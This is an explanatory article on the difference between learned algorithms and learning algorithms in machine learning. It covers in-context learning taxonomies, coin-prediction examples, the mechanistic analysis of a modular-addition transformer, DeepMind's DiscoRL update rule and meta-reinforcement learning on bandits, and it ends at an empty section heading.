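# Learned Algorithms and Learning Algorithms in Machine Learning

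## What the two terms mean and how they overlap

In machine learning, people choose a goal and supply data, and an automatic search fills in the details of a computer program. Most of the resulting programs today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training is the search for good values of those numbers, and it produces a procedure that turns inputs into outputs.

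A learned algorithm may or may not keep learning after training ends. A network trained to add two numbers uses the same method on its millionth sum as on its first and keeps nothing from the sums in between. Another network, whose parameters are also fixed after training, can get steadily better at a task absent from its training as examples of the task arrive in its input. Both networks run a learned algorithm, but only the second network's algorithm is also a learning algorithm.

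### Weights, activations and state

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, or parameters, which usually start random. During training, the network produces outputs for some of the data, a formula called the loss function scores how wrong they are, and a method called gradient descent calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the score. The training program applies these changes and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which a learning algorithm uses a training dataset to select parameter values and the resulting model then serves as a fixed system. Practitioners call this later stage inference, which *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*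 (2026) defines as applying a trained model to a new data point.

Activations are the temporary values that the network computes while turning an input into an output. They differ from input to input and are discarded afterwards unless the network carries them forward. The network's state is whatever it carries from one step to the next and can use later.

The amount of state depends on the design. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and passes a fixed-length list of numbers from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps intermediate values for every item in the input so far and can use any of them, so its state grows with the length of the input. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, describe state as a bottleneck because everything a system has learned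 from a sequence must pass through it before affecting a prediction. They also point out that in ordinary training by gradient descent, the state is the weights. Weights are therefore memory for the training process but fixed machinery for a finished network with frozen weights, which has to keep anything further it learns in its activations.

### An origin and a function

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on AI safety, defines the term "learned algorithm". It treats training as a search through possible algorithms, with each setting of the weights giving a different one, and calls the process that does the searching (typically gradient descent) the base optimiser. The accompanying glossary defines learned algorithms as the algorithms that a base optimiser searches through. The body of the paper uses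 the term for the model that the search generates. This second usage is narrower and more practical for finished systems, where a learned algorithm is the procedure that training has produced and that the network carries out when it runs.

This definition doesn't depend on what the procedure does. The paper uses a neutral word because a learned algorithm may or may not be a mesa-optimiser, which itself searches for options that score well on some objective. It could instead be a fixed rule for adding numbers.

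For "learning algorithm", Kirsch and colleagues start from any mapping of the form

$$(\{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)\},\; x') \mapsto y'$$

which takes a set of examples, each an input $x$ with its correct answer $y$, together with a new query $x'$, and returns a prediction $y'$. The learning algorithms are those mappings whose predictions improve as the set of examples grows. Here the definition is silent about origin. It makes no mention of weights or gradients either. Gradient descent qualifies, since a network trained on more labelled photographs usually labels the next photograph better. A frozen network can also qualify if the examples arrive as part of its input, and researchers call improvement of that sort in-context learning.

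"Learned" describes where an algorithm came from and "learning" describes what it does, and all four combinations occur. An addition routine written by a programmer is neither learned nor learning. Gradient descent is a learning algorithm that people wrote. A network trained to add runs a learned algorithm that does no learning. A network trained across many tasks, a process called meta-training, can end up able to adapt to a new task from examples alone, and the algorithm it uses to do so is both learned and learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this arrangement as two loops. In the outer loop, gradient-based training adjusts the parameters over a broad distribution of tasks. In the inner loop, which runs entirely at inference, the network adapts its internal representations to the examples it is given while its weights stay fixed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning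 in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes this as a shift from slow and often compute-intensive parameter updates to a fast computation inside the network.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes doubts that the overlap will matter much. He uses the example of a network trained to play Pac-Man, where an inner algorithm turns pixels into moves and an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. Only the outer one is a learning algorithm. Byrnes doubts that automated search is a good way to find new learning algorithms. He argues that search works well for procedures that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as recognising a truck in a photograph. Learning algorithms, he says, take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them directly. He concedes that OpenAI's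 trained large language model GPT-3 is a learning algorithm in one sense, because its earlier layers learn things from the input and its later layers apply them, but he doubts that it is the right kind for human-level AI.

The argument about computation applies most strongly to learning on the scale of a whole training run, and much less to small learners. A procedure that keeps a running tally and predicts from it meets Kirsch's definition and takes very little computation, so there is no obvious reason why training could not produce it. How much such procedures can learn and how long they retain it are separate questions.

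### Does it learn, and does it generalise?

The bare definition is broad enough to include a running tally, so Kirsch and colleagues sort the algorithms inside networks along two dimensions. An algorithm learns to the extent that its predictions improve as it receives more examples at inference. It generalises to the extent that it performs well on "instances, tasks, or datasets not seen before".

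A task is a fixed relation between inputs and correct answers, such as the one between pictures of handwritten digits and the labels 0 to 9. A new input to this task is a picture that was not in the training data, and its correct label follows from the same relation. A new task changes the relation, for example by shuffling the labels so that the correct answer for every picture of a three is "seven", or by replacing the digits with pictures of clothing. Any useful network can handle new inputs, even if it learns nothing after training. Testing on a held-out task, meaning one that the researchers excluded from training, is the only way to find out whether a network can acquire a relation that its weights do not already contain. Held-out tasks also vary in how new they are, since shuffled digit labels are closer to the original task than pictures of clothing are.

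Crossing the two dimensions gives four categories.

| | Works only on tasks like those in training | Works on new tasks too |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from examples | Task memorisation | Zero-shot generalisation |
| Gain from examples | Task identification | General-purpose learning |

In task memorisation, the network performs well on its training tasks immediately, using only its weights, and fails on others. In task identification, the examples help the network work out which familiar task it has been given. Zero-shot generalisation means doing well on an unseen task without any examples of it. A general-purpose learning algorithm improves with examples on both the training tasks and significantly different ones. By training transformers on growing numbers of relabelled image tasks, Kirsch and colleagues produced all of these behaviours except zero-shot generalisation.

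Papers use different vocabulary, and "memorisation" is the most confusing term. Gibson and colleagues use it for what Kirsch calls task identification, reasoning that the network must store every candidate task in its weights. This usage is defensible, but a network that is "memorising" in their sense still uses its examples.

### Three coin predictors

To illustrate the categories, suppose each task is a coin with a fixed bias, which is its probability of landing heads. The examples are the tosses so far, and the prediction is the probability that the next toss is heads.

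The constant predictor always answers 0.7.

The two-coin predictor has two biases built in, 0.7 and 0.3, and treats them as equally likely before the first toss. It then uses the tosses to work out which coin it has. Suppose 10 tosses give 2 heads. The 0.7 coin produces that particular sequence with probability $0.7^2 \times 0.3^8$, and the 0.3 coin with probability $0.3^2 \times 0.7^8$. The ratio is $(3/7)^6$, or about 0.006, so the odds are roughly 161 to 1 in favour of the 0.3 coin. Averaging the two biases with those odds as weights gives a prediction of about 0.302.

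The counting predictor outputs (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which for the same tosses is 3/12, or 0.25. The added numbers act like one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and they keep the estimate from reaching 0 or 1 after the first few tosses. The formula goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the 18th century and follows exactly from assuming that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Under that assumption, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses the plausibility of a bias $p$ is proportional to $p^h(1-p)^{n-h}$, and the mean of that distribution is $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

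The last two rows of the table use the average number of heads from a coin of bias 0.05, which matches neither of the built-in values.

| Tosses so far | Constant | Two-coin | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 heads in 10 | 0.7 | 0.302 | 0.25 |
| 5 heads in 100 | 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.059 |
| 50 heads in 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.051 |

Only the counting predictor converges on the coin's true bias. With more data, the two-coin predictor just becomes more certain of 0.3, the closer of its two options. In Kirsch's terms, the constant predictor shows task memorisation and the two-coin predictor shows task identification. The counting predictor can learn any bias, but calling it "general-purpose" would be an overstatement. If a coin strictly alternated heads and tails, the predictor would settle on 0.5 and never learn the pattern. Zero-shot generalisation has no counterpart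 here, because it would require information about a new coin besides its tosses, such as a bias stamped on the rim.

Which of the three predictors is best depends on the mixture of coins. Each is the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest expected error, for some mixture: the constant predictor where every coin has bias 0.7, the two-coin predictor where 0.7 and 0.3 are equally common, and the counting predictor where all biases are equally common. So training a network on tosses of only two coins does not favor the counting rule. If the coin has bias 0.3, then after 100 tosses the two-coin predictor is practically exact, while the counting predictor still typically misses by about 0.045. Gibson and colleagues make the general point that identifying a stored task takes less data than estimating from scratch, but requires encoding every candidate in the weights.

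Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied a version of this problem with urns instead of coins and several types of ball instead of heads and tails. Their "memorising" predictor weighs up the urns from training, as the two-coin predictor does with its coins. Their "generalising" predictor counts the balls drawn so far and adds one imaginary ball of each type. They found that transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few urns and like the generalising predictor when trained on many.

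The two-coin predictor is a learning algorithm by the bare definition when it is used on its own two coins, since its predictions improve with data on average. However, it learns only which of the two coins is being tossed. It needs to keep only one number, heads minus tails, while the counting predictor keeps two, heads and tosses. These numbers are each predictor's whole state, and they form a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that loses nothing the prediction needs. A trained network with frozen weights would have to store such tallies in its activations, and it would lose them when the next sequence began. Neither rule is a learned algorithm while it exists only as a formula that a person wrote down. If training led a network to the counting rule, that rule would be both a learned algorithm and a learning algorithm.

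### Telling the procedures apart

The rules for the coin predictors can be read directly, but researchers must work out what procedure a trained network's many weights implement, and improvement alone can mislead them. On the coin of bias 0.05, the two-coin predictor moves from 0.5 to 0.3, so its error falls from 0.45 to 0.25 on a task it has no means of learning. On a fair coin, it starts at the right answer and chance moves it away. A run of 100 tosses typically leaves a surplus of about eight heads or eight tails, which is enough for odds of nearly 900 to 1 in favour of one of its two wrong answers.

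Researchers therefore combine four kinds of test. They measure whether predictions improve as examples of a task accumulate while the weights stay frozen, which rules out anything like the constant predictor. They repeat the measurement on held-out tasks, preferably ones so different from the training tasks that treating them as the nearest training task would give a poor answer. They write candidate procedures by hand and check which one the network's predictions match most closely, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with two predictors and Gibson and colleagues did with four. Finally, they inspect the network's internals and intervene on them, for example by replacing the signal along one connection with its average value, as Gibson and colleagues did, and measuring how much the prediction changes.

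## Two clear cases: a network that adds and a rule that trains other networks

Looking inside a network works best when the network is small and the task is simple. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked inside a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17.

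The network's input is two numbers, $a$ and $b$, followed by an equals sign. Its output is a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. By the end of training, it got nearly all of the test pairs right, so it can't simply have stored the training answers.

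### Addition by rotation

The first layer, called the embedding, turns each number $a$ into a list of 128 values. After training, these values are almost entirely sines and cosines of the form $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. A cosine and a sine together give a position on a circle, so each frequency is like a dial with 113 marks whose hand moves $k$ marks every time $a$ goes up by one. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These five are not special. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses how two-layer networks learn the task, the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron.

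To add the numbers, the network adds their angles. Its middle layers do this by multiplying sines and cosines. If $\alpha$ is the angle of the first number, $w_k a$, and $\beta$ is the angle of the second, $w_k b$, the multiplication follows two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

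The output layer then compares the total angle, $w_k(a+b)$, with the angle of each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This quantity reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct sum.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 marks come to 112, almost one full turn. The network widens the margin by adding the scores from all five frequencies. The waves all peak at the correct sum and largely cancel elsewhere, so with equal weights the correct answer gets a total of 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4.

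Finding sines and cosines in a network doesn't prove that it relies on them, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They approximated 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with trigonometric formulas, each using a single frequency, and replaced each neuron's output with its formula's value. Accuracy didn't change and the loss rose by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The loss was already about 0.0000002, so the size of that improvement matters less than the fact that everything outside the five frequencies could be removed without harm. When they instead removed the ten directions in the middle layer's activations that feed the five sines and five cosines of the output, the loss jumped to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get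 by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

### Delayed generalisation

The network took time to learn this procedure. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data before climbing to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation, or grokking.

After working out the final procedure, Nanda and colleagues looked for traces of it earlier in training. At each stage, they measured how well the network would do using only the five frequencies, and how well it would do on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. The trigonometric procedure then formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, although the loss on held-out pairs stayed flat. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only after that, as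 the memorised answers faded.

The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks every weight. The trigonometric procedure can fit the training pairs with smaller weights than a stored list of answers needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the jump never happened, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, describes this as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The explanation has also led to successful predictions, including "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising after further training on too little data.

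More recent work complicates the contrast between a stored list and a procedure. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, weight decay prunes surplus frequencies from a noisy version of the trigonometric solution until a clean one remains, so the early network may already contain a rough form of the later one. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a measure that tracks this without knowing in advance which frequencies will survive. The measure averages each hidden feature over all pairs with the same sum and calculates how much of the feature's variation remains. If all of it remains, the features depend only on the sum.

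### Correct answers without learning

The network did all of this learning during training, where gradient descent was the learning algorithm, and it stopped learning when its weights were frozen. Suppose the trained network then receives 50 + 80, a pair that was not in the training data. It turns the numbers into angles, adds the angles and scores the candidate answers, as it does for any other pair. This procedure works for every pair, so the network gets the answer right without learning anything new. A transformer could in principle infer the rule from worked examples in its input, but this one's input only has room for two numbers and an equals sign.

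The held-out pairs are new inputs to a task the network already has. Subtraction or addition modulo 107 would be a new task, and on either one the network would go on returning sums modulo 113. The network therefore belongs under task memorisation in Kirsch's table. Memorisation here means that the weights store the rule for one task. The network is best known for having stopped memorising in another sense, that of storing an answer for each sum.

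### The Clock and the Pizza

Not every network trained to add learns the trigonometric procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that small changes in a network's design could produce a different procedure. They called the one from Nanda's work the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the angles of the two points. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 12 and 1 and the midpoint between 10 and 3 lie on the same straight line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 1. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. For each frequency, the resulting score is

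$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

which is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor. This factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza can't tell them apart even though their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles, since pairs that are opposite each other on one circle needn't be on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to its leading circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with the leading three it got 91.4%.

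The extra factor also makes it possible to identify the procedure from the scores. The correct answer's score depends strongly on the difference between $a$ and $b$ in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 (complete) to 1 (none). The value was 0.17 for a network with its attention mechanism held constant and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. After they isolated single circles in the first network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

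They explain the difference by what each procedure requires. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers of neurons compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. The learning rule seems to matter less. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the same measure to networks that had learned addition modulo 31 under several different learning rules, and all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, on the Clock side.

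However, most of the networks in Zhong's experiments ran neither procedure in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the paper's strict standard for a circle. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those to be analysed later.

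*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these varied solutions share a common method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller moduli like this, but a frequency can narrow down the answer in roughly the same way. Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes between answers that are 8 apart, so it leaves a set of candidates spaced about 8 apart. The other frequencies give sets with other spacings, and only the correct answer is in all of them. The paper reports that this description fits all the architectures it examined. If so, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms only when described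 in more detail than this.

### A rule that trains other networks

The adding network outputs an answer, and doing so changes nothing in the network. The output of DiscoRL, a rule from Google DeepMind, changes the weights of another network. DiscoRL's own weights stay fixed, like those of the adding network.

DiscoRL is a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives rewards. The agent is usually a neural network, and an update rule, normally written by people, determines how its weights change in response to what happened. In DQN, a standard example from 2015, the network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The rule then moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next situation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) investigated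 whether an automatic search could find alternatives to such basic ideas. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with a neural network called the meta-network. A trained rule of this sort is a learned optimiser in a broad sense, although here an ordinary hand-written optimiser still makes the final changes to the weights.

The meta-network receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent: the probabilities it should have given to its actions and the values its predictions should have had. The optimiser then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. In DQN, people decided that the network should predict future reward, but some of a DiscoRL agent's predictions have no meaning until they acquire one in meta-training. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions came to carry information about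 what would happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how random the agent's choices would be.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, writes out a single update, which looks like this without some bookkeeping terms:

$$(u_t,\, r_{t+1}) = U_\eta(\tau_t, r_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Opt}(\theta_t, u_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the agent's recent experience, including its predictions, and $r_t$ is a state that the rule carries from one update to the next. The rule $U$ has weights $\eta$ and produces an update signal $u_t$, which the optimiser uses to change the agent's weights $\theta_t$. The rule's own weights $\eta$ have no time index because they stay the same throughout.

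Meta-training sets $\eta$. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Many agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment. The training program estimates how well they do, works backwards through their updates to find how a small change in $\eta$ would have improved their performance, and makes that change. Oh and colleagues produced one version of the rule, Disco57, from the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. For a second version, Disco103, they added two more collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent study of such rules.

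### How well the discovered rule transfers

To test the finished rule, researchers hold $\eta$ fixed and train new agents from random weights in environments not used for discovery. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both versions of the rule on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing rules on several benchmarks. It also improved as they increased the number and variety of environments used for discovery.

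Independent results are more mixed. Gaspard trained small agents on six games using Disco103, DQN or a rule whose weights were still random. The table shows the average final score of five agents after each had played for 4 million steps.

| Game | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
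| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Acrobot and LunarLander are the best evidence on transfer, since neither was among the discovery environments. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a given height, and it loses a point for every step until it succeeds or reaches the 500-step limit. Agents trained by the random rule almost never succeeded, while those trained by Disco103 needed about 97 steps. Disco103 therefore clearly works on a game it was not discovered on, although DQN did slightly better. The four Atari games were in the discovery set, but Gaspard's agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of images. The test may understate what Disco103 can do, because Oh and colleagues used a different kind of agent in discovery and trained it for 20 million to 200 million steps.

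Luo compared Disco103 with DQN on simple environments, using a scale on which random play scores 0 and ideal play scores 1. In a paddle-and-ball game that never restarts, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN scored 0.77. DQN did better in a tracking task, scoring 0.96 to Disco103's 0.73. The two scored about the same on a test of exploration with rare rewards.

Luo also examined the rule's internal state. In one version of a game about catching a falling ball, agents normally scored 0.97. Resetting the state to zero after every update reduced this to 0.79, but freezing the state after 400 updates only reduced it to 0.95. So the state accumulates useful information about an agent's training as it proceeds, and in this game most of the benefit came early.

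Gaspard also tried discovering a rule from scratch, using sixteen artificial games in which random neural networks determine what happens and what earns a reward. The resulting rule did better than its random starting point on all 26 test games, including the six in the table, but did worse than DQN on those six. This was a single discovery run on a small budget, so it is weak evidence of how good such a rule could become. The comparison with the starting point does isolate the effect of meta-training, because the agents and the optimiser were the same and only $\eta$ differed.

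These results count against Byrnes's doubt that automated search is a good way to find learning algorithms, but they aren't conclusive. The search found a rule that works on unfamiliar games, but people still supplied the optimiser, the agents' structure and the idea of learning from targets. A rule that people wrote in 2015 also remains better on several of the games. It's also unclear which kind of search is best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe "a severe lack of comparison" between the available methods.

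In DiscoRL, the learning algorithm is the rule together with a fresh agent and an optimiser. The agent stores what it learns about a game in its own weights, where it stays even if someone disconnects the rule. The rule's internal state lasts only for one agent's training, and its weights never change, so the rule doesn't get better at training agents as it trains more of them.

### When does a network implement an algorithm?

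It seems natural to say that Nanda's network implements the Clock, but it isn't obvious what would make this true, since the network's weights are just numbers, with no list of instructions among them. Morrison (2024) reviews the usual answers and proposes a new one in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, a short paper for a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience.

The standard answer is that a network implements an algorithm if it has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. Morrison's example is a network that maps 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add two ($2x+2$), or add one and then double ($2(x+1)$). On the standard view, it adds first only if some part of it represents $x+1$. Nanda and colleagues met this standard when they found the sine and cosine of the summed angles in their network's middle layer and showed that the network failed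 without them. Morrison objects that researchers have found such parts in only a handful of cases, perhaps because networks rarely have them. Zhong's networks without circular embeddings might seem to support him, but they may have such parts that nobody has identified yet.

Another answer is to compare only inputs and outputs, including the outputs for new inputs. This can't distinguish $2x+2$ from $2(x+1)$, since they agree on every number. Whether it can distinguish the Clock from the Pizza depends on what counts as an output. Two accurate networks give the same answer to every sum, but the scores behind those answers differ, and Zhong and colleagues used those differences to tell the networks apart. Some philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that algorithms are the wrong way to understand neural networks.

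Morrison proposes that the algorithm a network implements depends on what it can learn quickly afterwards. To learn $4x+2$, a network that implements $2x+2$ has to change one number. A network that implements $2(x+1)$ has to change two, because the new formula is $4(x+\tfrac{1}{2})$. Learning $4x+4$ instead takes two changes to $2x+2$ but only one to $2(x+1)$. A network that had memorised the four answers would have to change all of them in either case. Morrison trained two small networks on $2x+2$, identical except for their random starting weights, and then retrained each on six other mappings. One was faster at learning mappings like $4x+4$ and the other at learning mappings like $4x+2$. By his definition, the first doesn't implement $2x+2$ but might implement $2(x+1)$, and the reverse holds for the second.

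This proposal can distinguish between algorithms with identical outputs even when nobody has found the relevant parts. It should also apply to modular addition. A network that runs the Clock could learn to compute $a+b+5$ by rotating its output through a fixed angle, while a network with a stored list would have to change every entry.

Learning speed, however, depends on how the later training works. Morrison accepts that, on his definition, the algorithm depends partly on the learning rule and the training data. This implies that two copies of a frozen network, with the same weights and the same activations for every input, could implement different algorithms just because they come with different learning rules. That is hard to accept as a description of what a frozen network does when it runs. Learning speed is more convincing as evidence about a network's internal structure than as a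 definition of its algorithm.

No one has explained DiscoRL's individual steps nearly as fully as those of the modular addition network. Luo calls the way Disco103 computes its updates a black box, and his interventions show that its internal state matters but don't reveal the full procedure. This doesn't cast doubt on whether the rule and a fresh agent together form a learning algorithm, because Kirsch's definition requires only that performance improve with data, which researchers can check without examining the internal steps. Identifying which learning algorithm it is would take the kind of evidence about internal parts that Nanda and colleagues collected for addition.

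## A recurrent network that plays slot machines

Unlike the agents that DiscoRL trains, which store what they learn in their weights, a network with fixed weights has to store what it learns in its state. The best-studied small example is a recurrent network that plays slot machines.

In a bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the machines, and researchers call each machine an arm. The player pulls one arm per turn and sees only what that arm pays. A player who always pulls the arm that has paid best so far may never find out that another is better, but each turn on a different arm gives up a likely payout from that one. A good player balances trying other arms (exploration) against using what they already know (exploitation), and the right balance depends on how many turns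 remain.

### Training on many machines

Two groups trained recurrent networks on bandit problems in 2016: Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *RL²*. At each turn, the network receives its previous action and the reward that followed, and outputs a probability for each arm. An episode is a run of turns on one set of arms. At the start of each episode, the training program draws new payout chances without revealing them and resets the network's state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many episodes to raise the total reward. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

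The payout chances must change between episodes because, if the left arm were always better, training could store "pull left" in the weights. When the better arm varies, no fixed choice does well, and the network can earn more only by using the rewards it has just received. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) draws the same contrast with mazes. An agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained in many learns a strategy for exploring new ones.

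After training the network, the researchers froze its weights and gave it arms with new payout chances. It tried both arms early in the episode and then settled on the better one, using only its state to keep track of the results. Duan and colleagues also trained networks to navigate mazes, keeping the state across several attempts at the same maze so that later attempts could benefit from earlier ones.

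A second paper by Wang and colleagues, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), compared such networks with brains. In one test, periods when the payout chances were stable alternated with periods when they changed often. People rely more on recent results when the chances change often, and the network did the same even though its weights were frozen. Its effective learning rate, meaning how strongly each new result changed its choices, differed greatly from the learning rate of the algorithm that had trained it.

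The idea is older than these papers. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, in *Learning to learn using gradient descent* (2001), trained a recurrent network on many different mathematical functions. Along with each new input, the network received the correct answer to the previous one. After training, it could learn a new function of the same family from these answers without changing its weights.

### Why training favours counting

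Ortega and colleagues explain why such training should produce something like the counting predictor. In a simple version of their argument, the training program picks a coin with a random bias and tosses it repeatedly, and the network predicts each toss without being given the bias. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose all biases between 0 and 1 are equally common, and consider only the training sequences that begin heads, heads, tails. Coins that favour heads produce more of these sequences than coins that favour tails, and on average 60% of the sequences continue with heads. The prediction with the lowest average penalty after this opening is therefore 0.6. The counting predictor gives the same answer, (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). The training program doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on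 evidence, because the sequences already occur in the proportions the rule would give.

For any mixture of tasks, the best prediction is

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ is the hidden task (here, the coin's bias), $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before step $t$, and $x_t$ is the next observation. The formula averages the predictions of all possible tasks, weighting each task by its plausibility given the data so far. Any predictor that departs from this average has a higher expected penalty.

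A recurrent network can't look back at the earlier tosses, so to predict well it must carry forward a sufficient statistic. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of 10 tosses and plotted its states along the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed a grid that closely resembled a plot of the number of heads against the number of tails.

The argument requires that some setting of the weights can express the best predictor and that training finds it. Bandits make the second requirement harder to meet. The training program can score a coin prediction against the next toss, but it has no correct pulls to compare the network's choices with, so training has to improve those choices and the network's use of past results at the same time.

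### A worked example with two arms

Suppose a winning pull pays 1 and a losing pull pays nothing, each arm's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an episode lasts 11 turns. A player pulls only arm A for the first nine turns, winning five and losing four. The counting predictor's formula gives the next pull a 6/11 (about 0.545) chance of winning on A and a 1/2 chance on B.

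If only one turn were left, A would be the better choice. With two turns left, the comparison changes.

| Next pull | Expected win on this turn | Expected win on the last turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.545 | 0.545 | 1.091 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.606 | 1.106 |

Pulling B lowers the expected reward on this turn by about 0.045, but the result helps the player choose the next arm. If B wins, its estimate rises to 2/3 and the player pulls it again. If B loses, its estimate falls to 1/3 and the player goes back to A, whose estimate is still 0.545. The expected reward on the last turn is therefore the average of 2/3 and 0.545, or 0.606. The best policy is to pull B first, even though it looks worse and only one turn remains to use the result.

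This player needs only four numbers: the wins and losses on A and the wins and losses on B. The order of the results doesn't matter, and the total number of pulls shows how many turns remain. In an episode of 20 turns, more than a trillion sequences of choices and results are possible, but they lead to only 1,771 sets of counts. A network that tracks the counts can respond the same way to every history with the same counts.

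### Comparing the network with an ideal player

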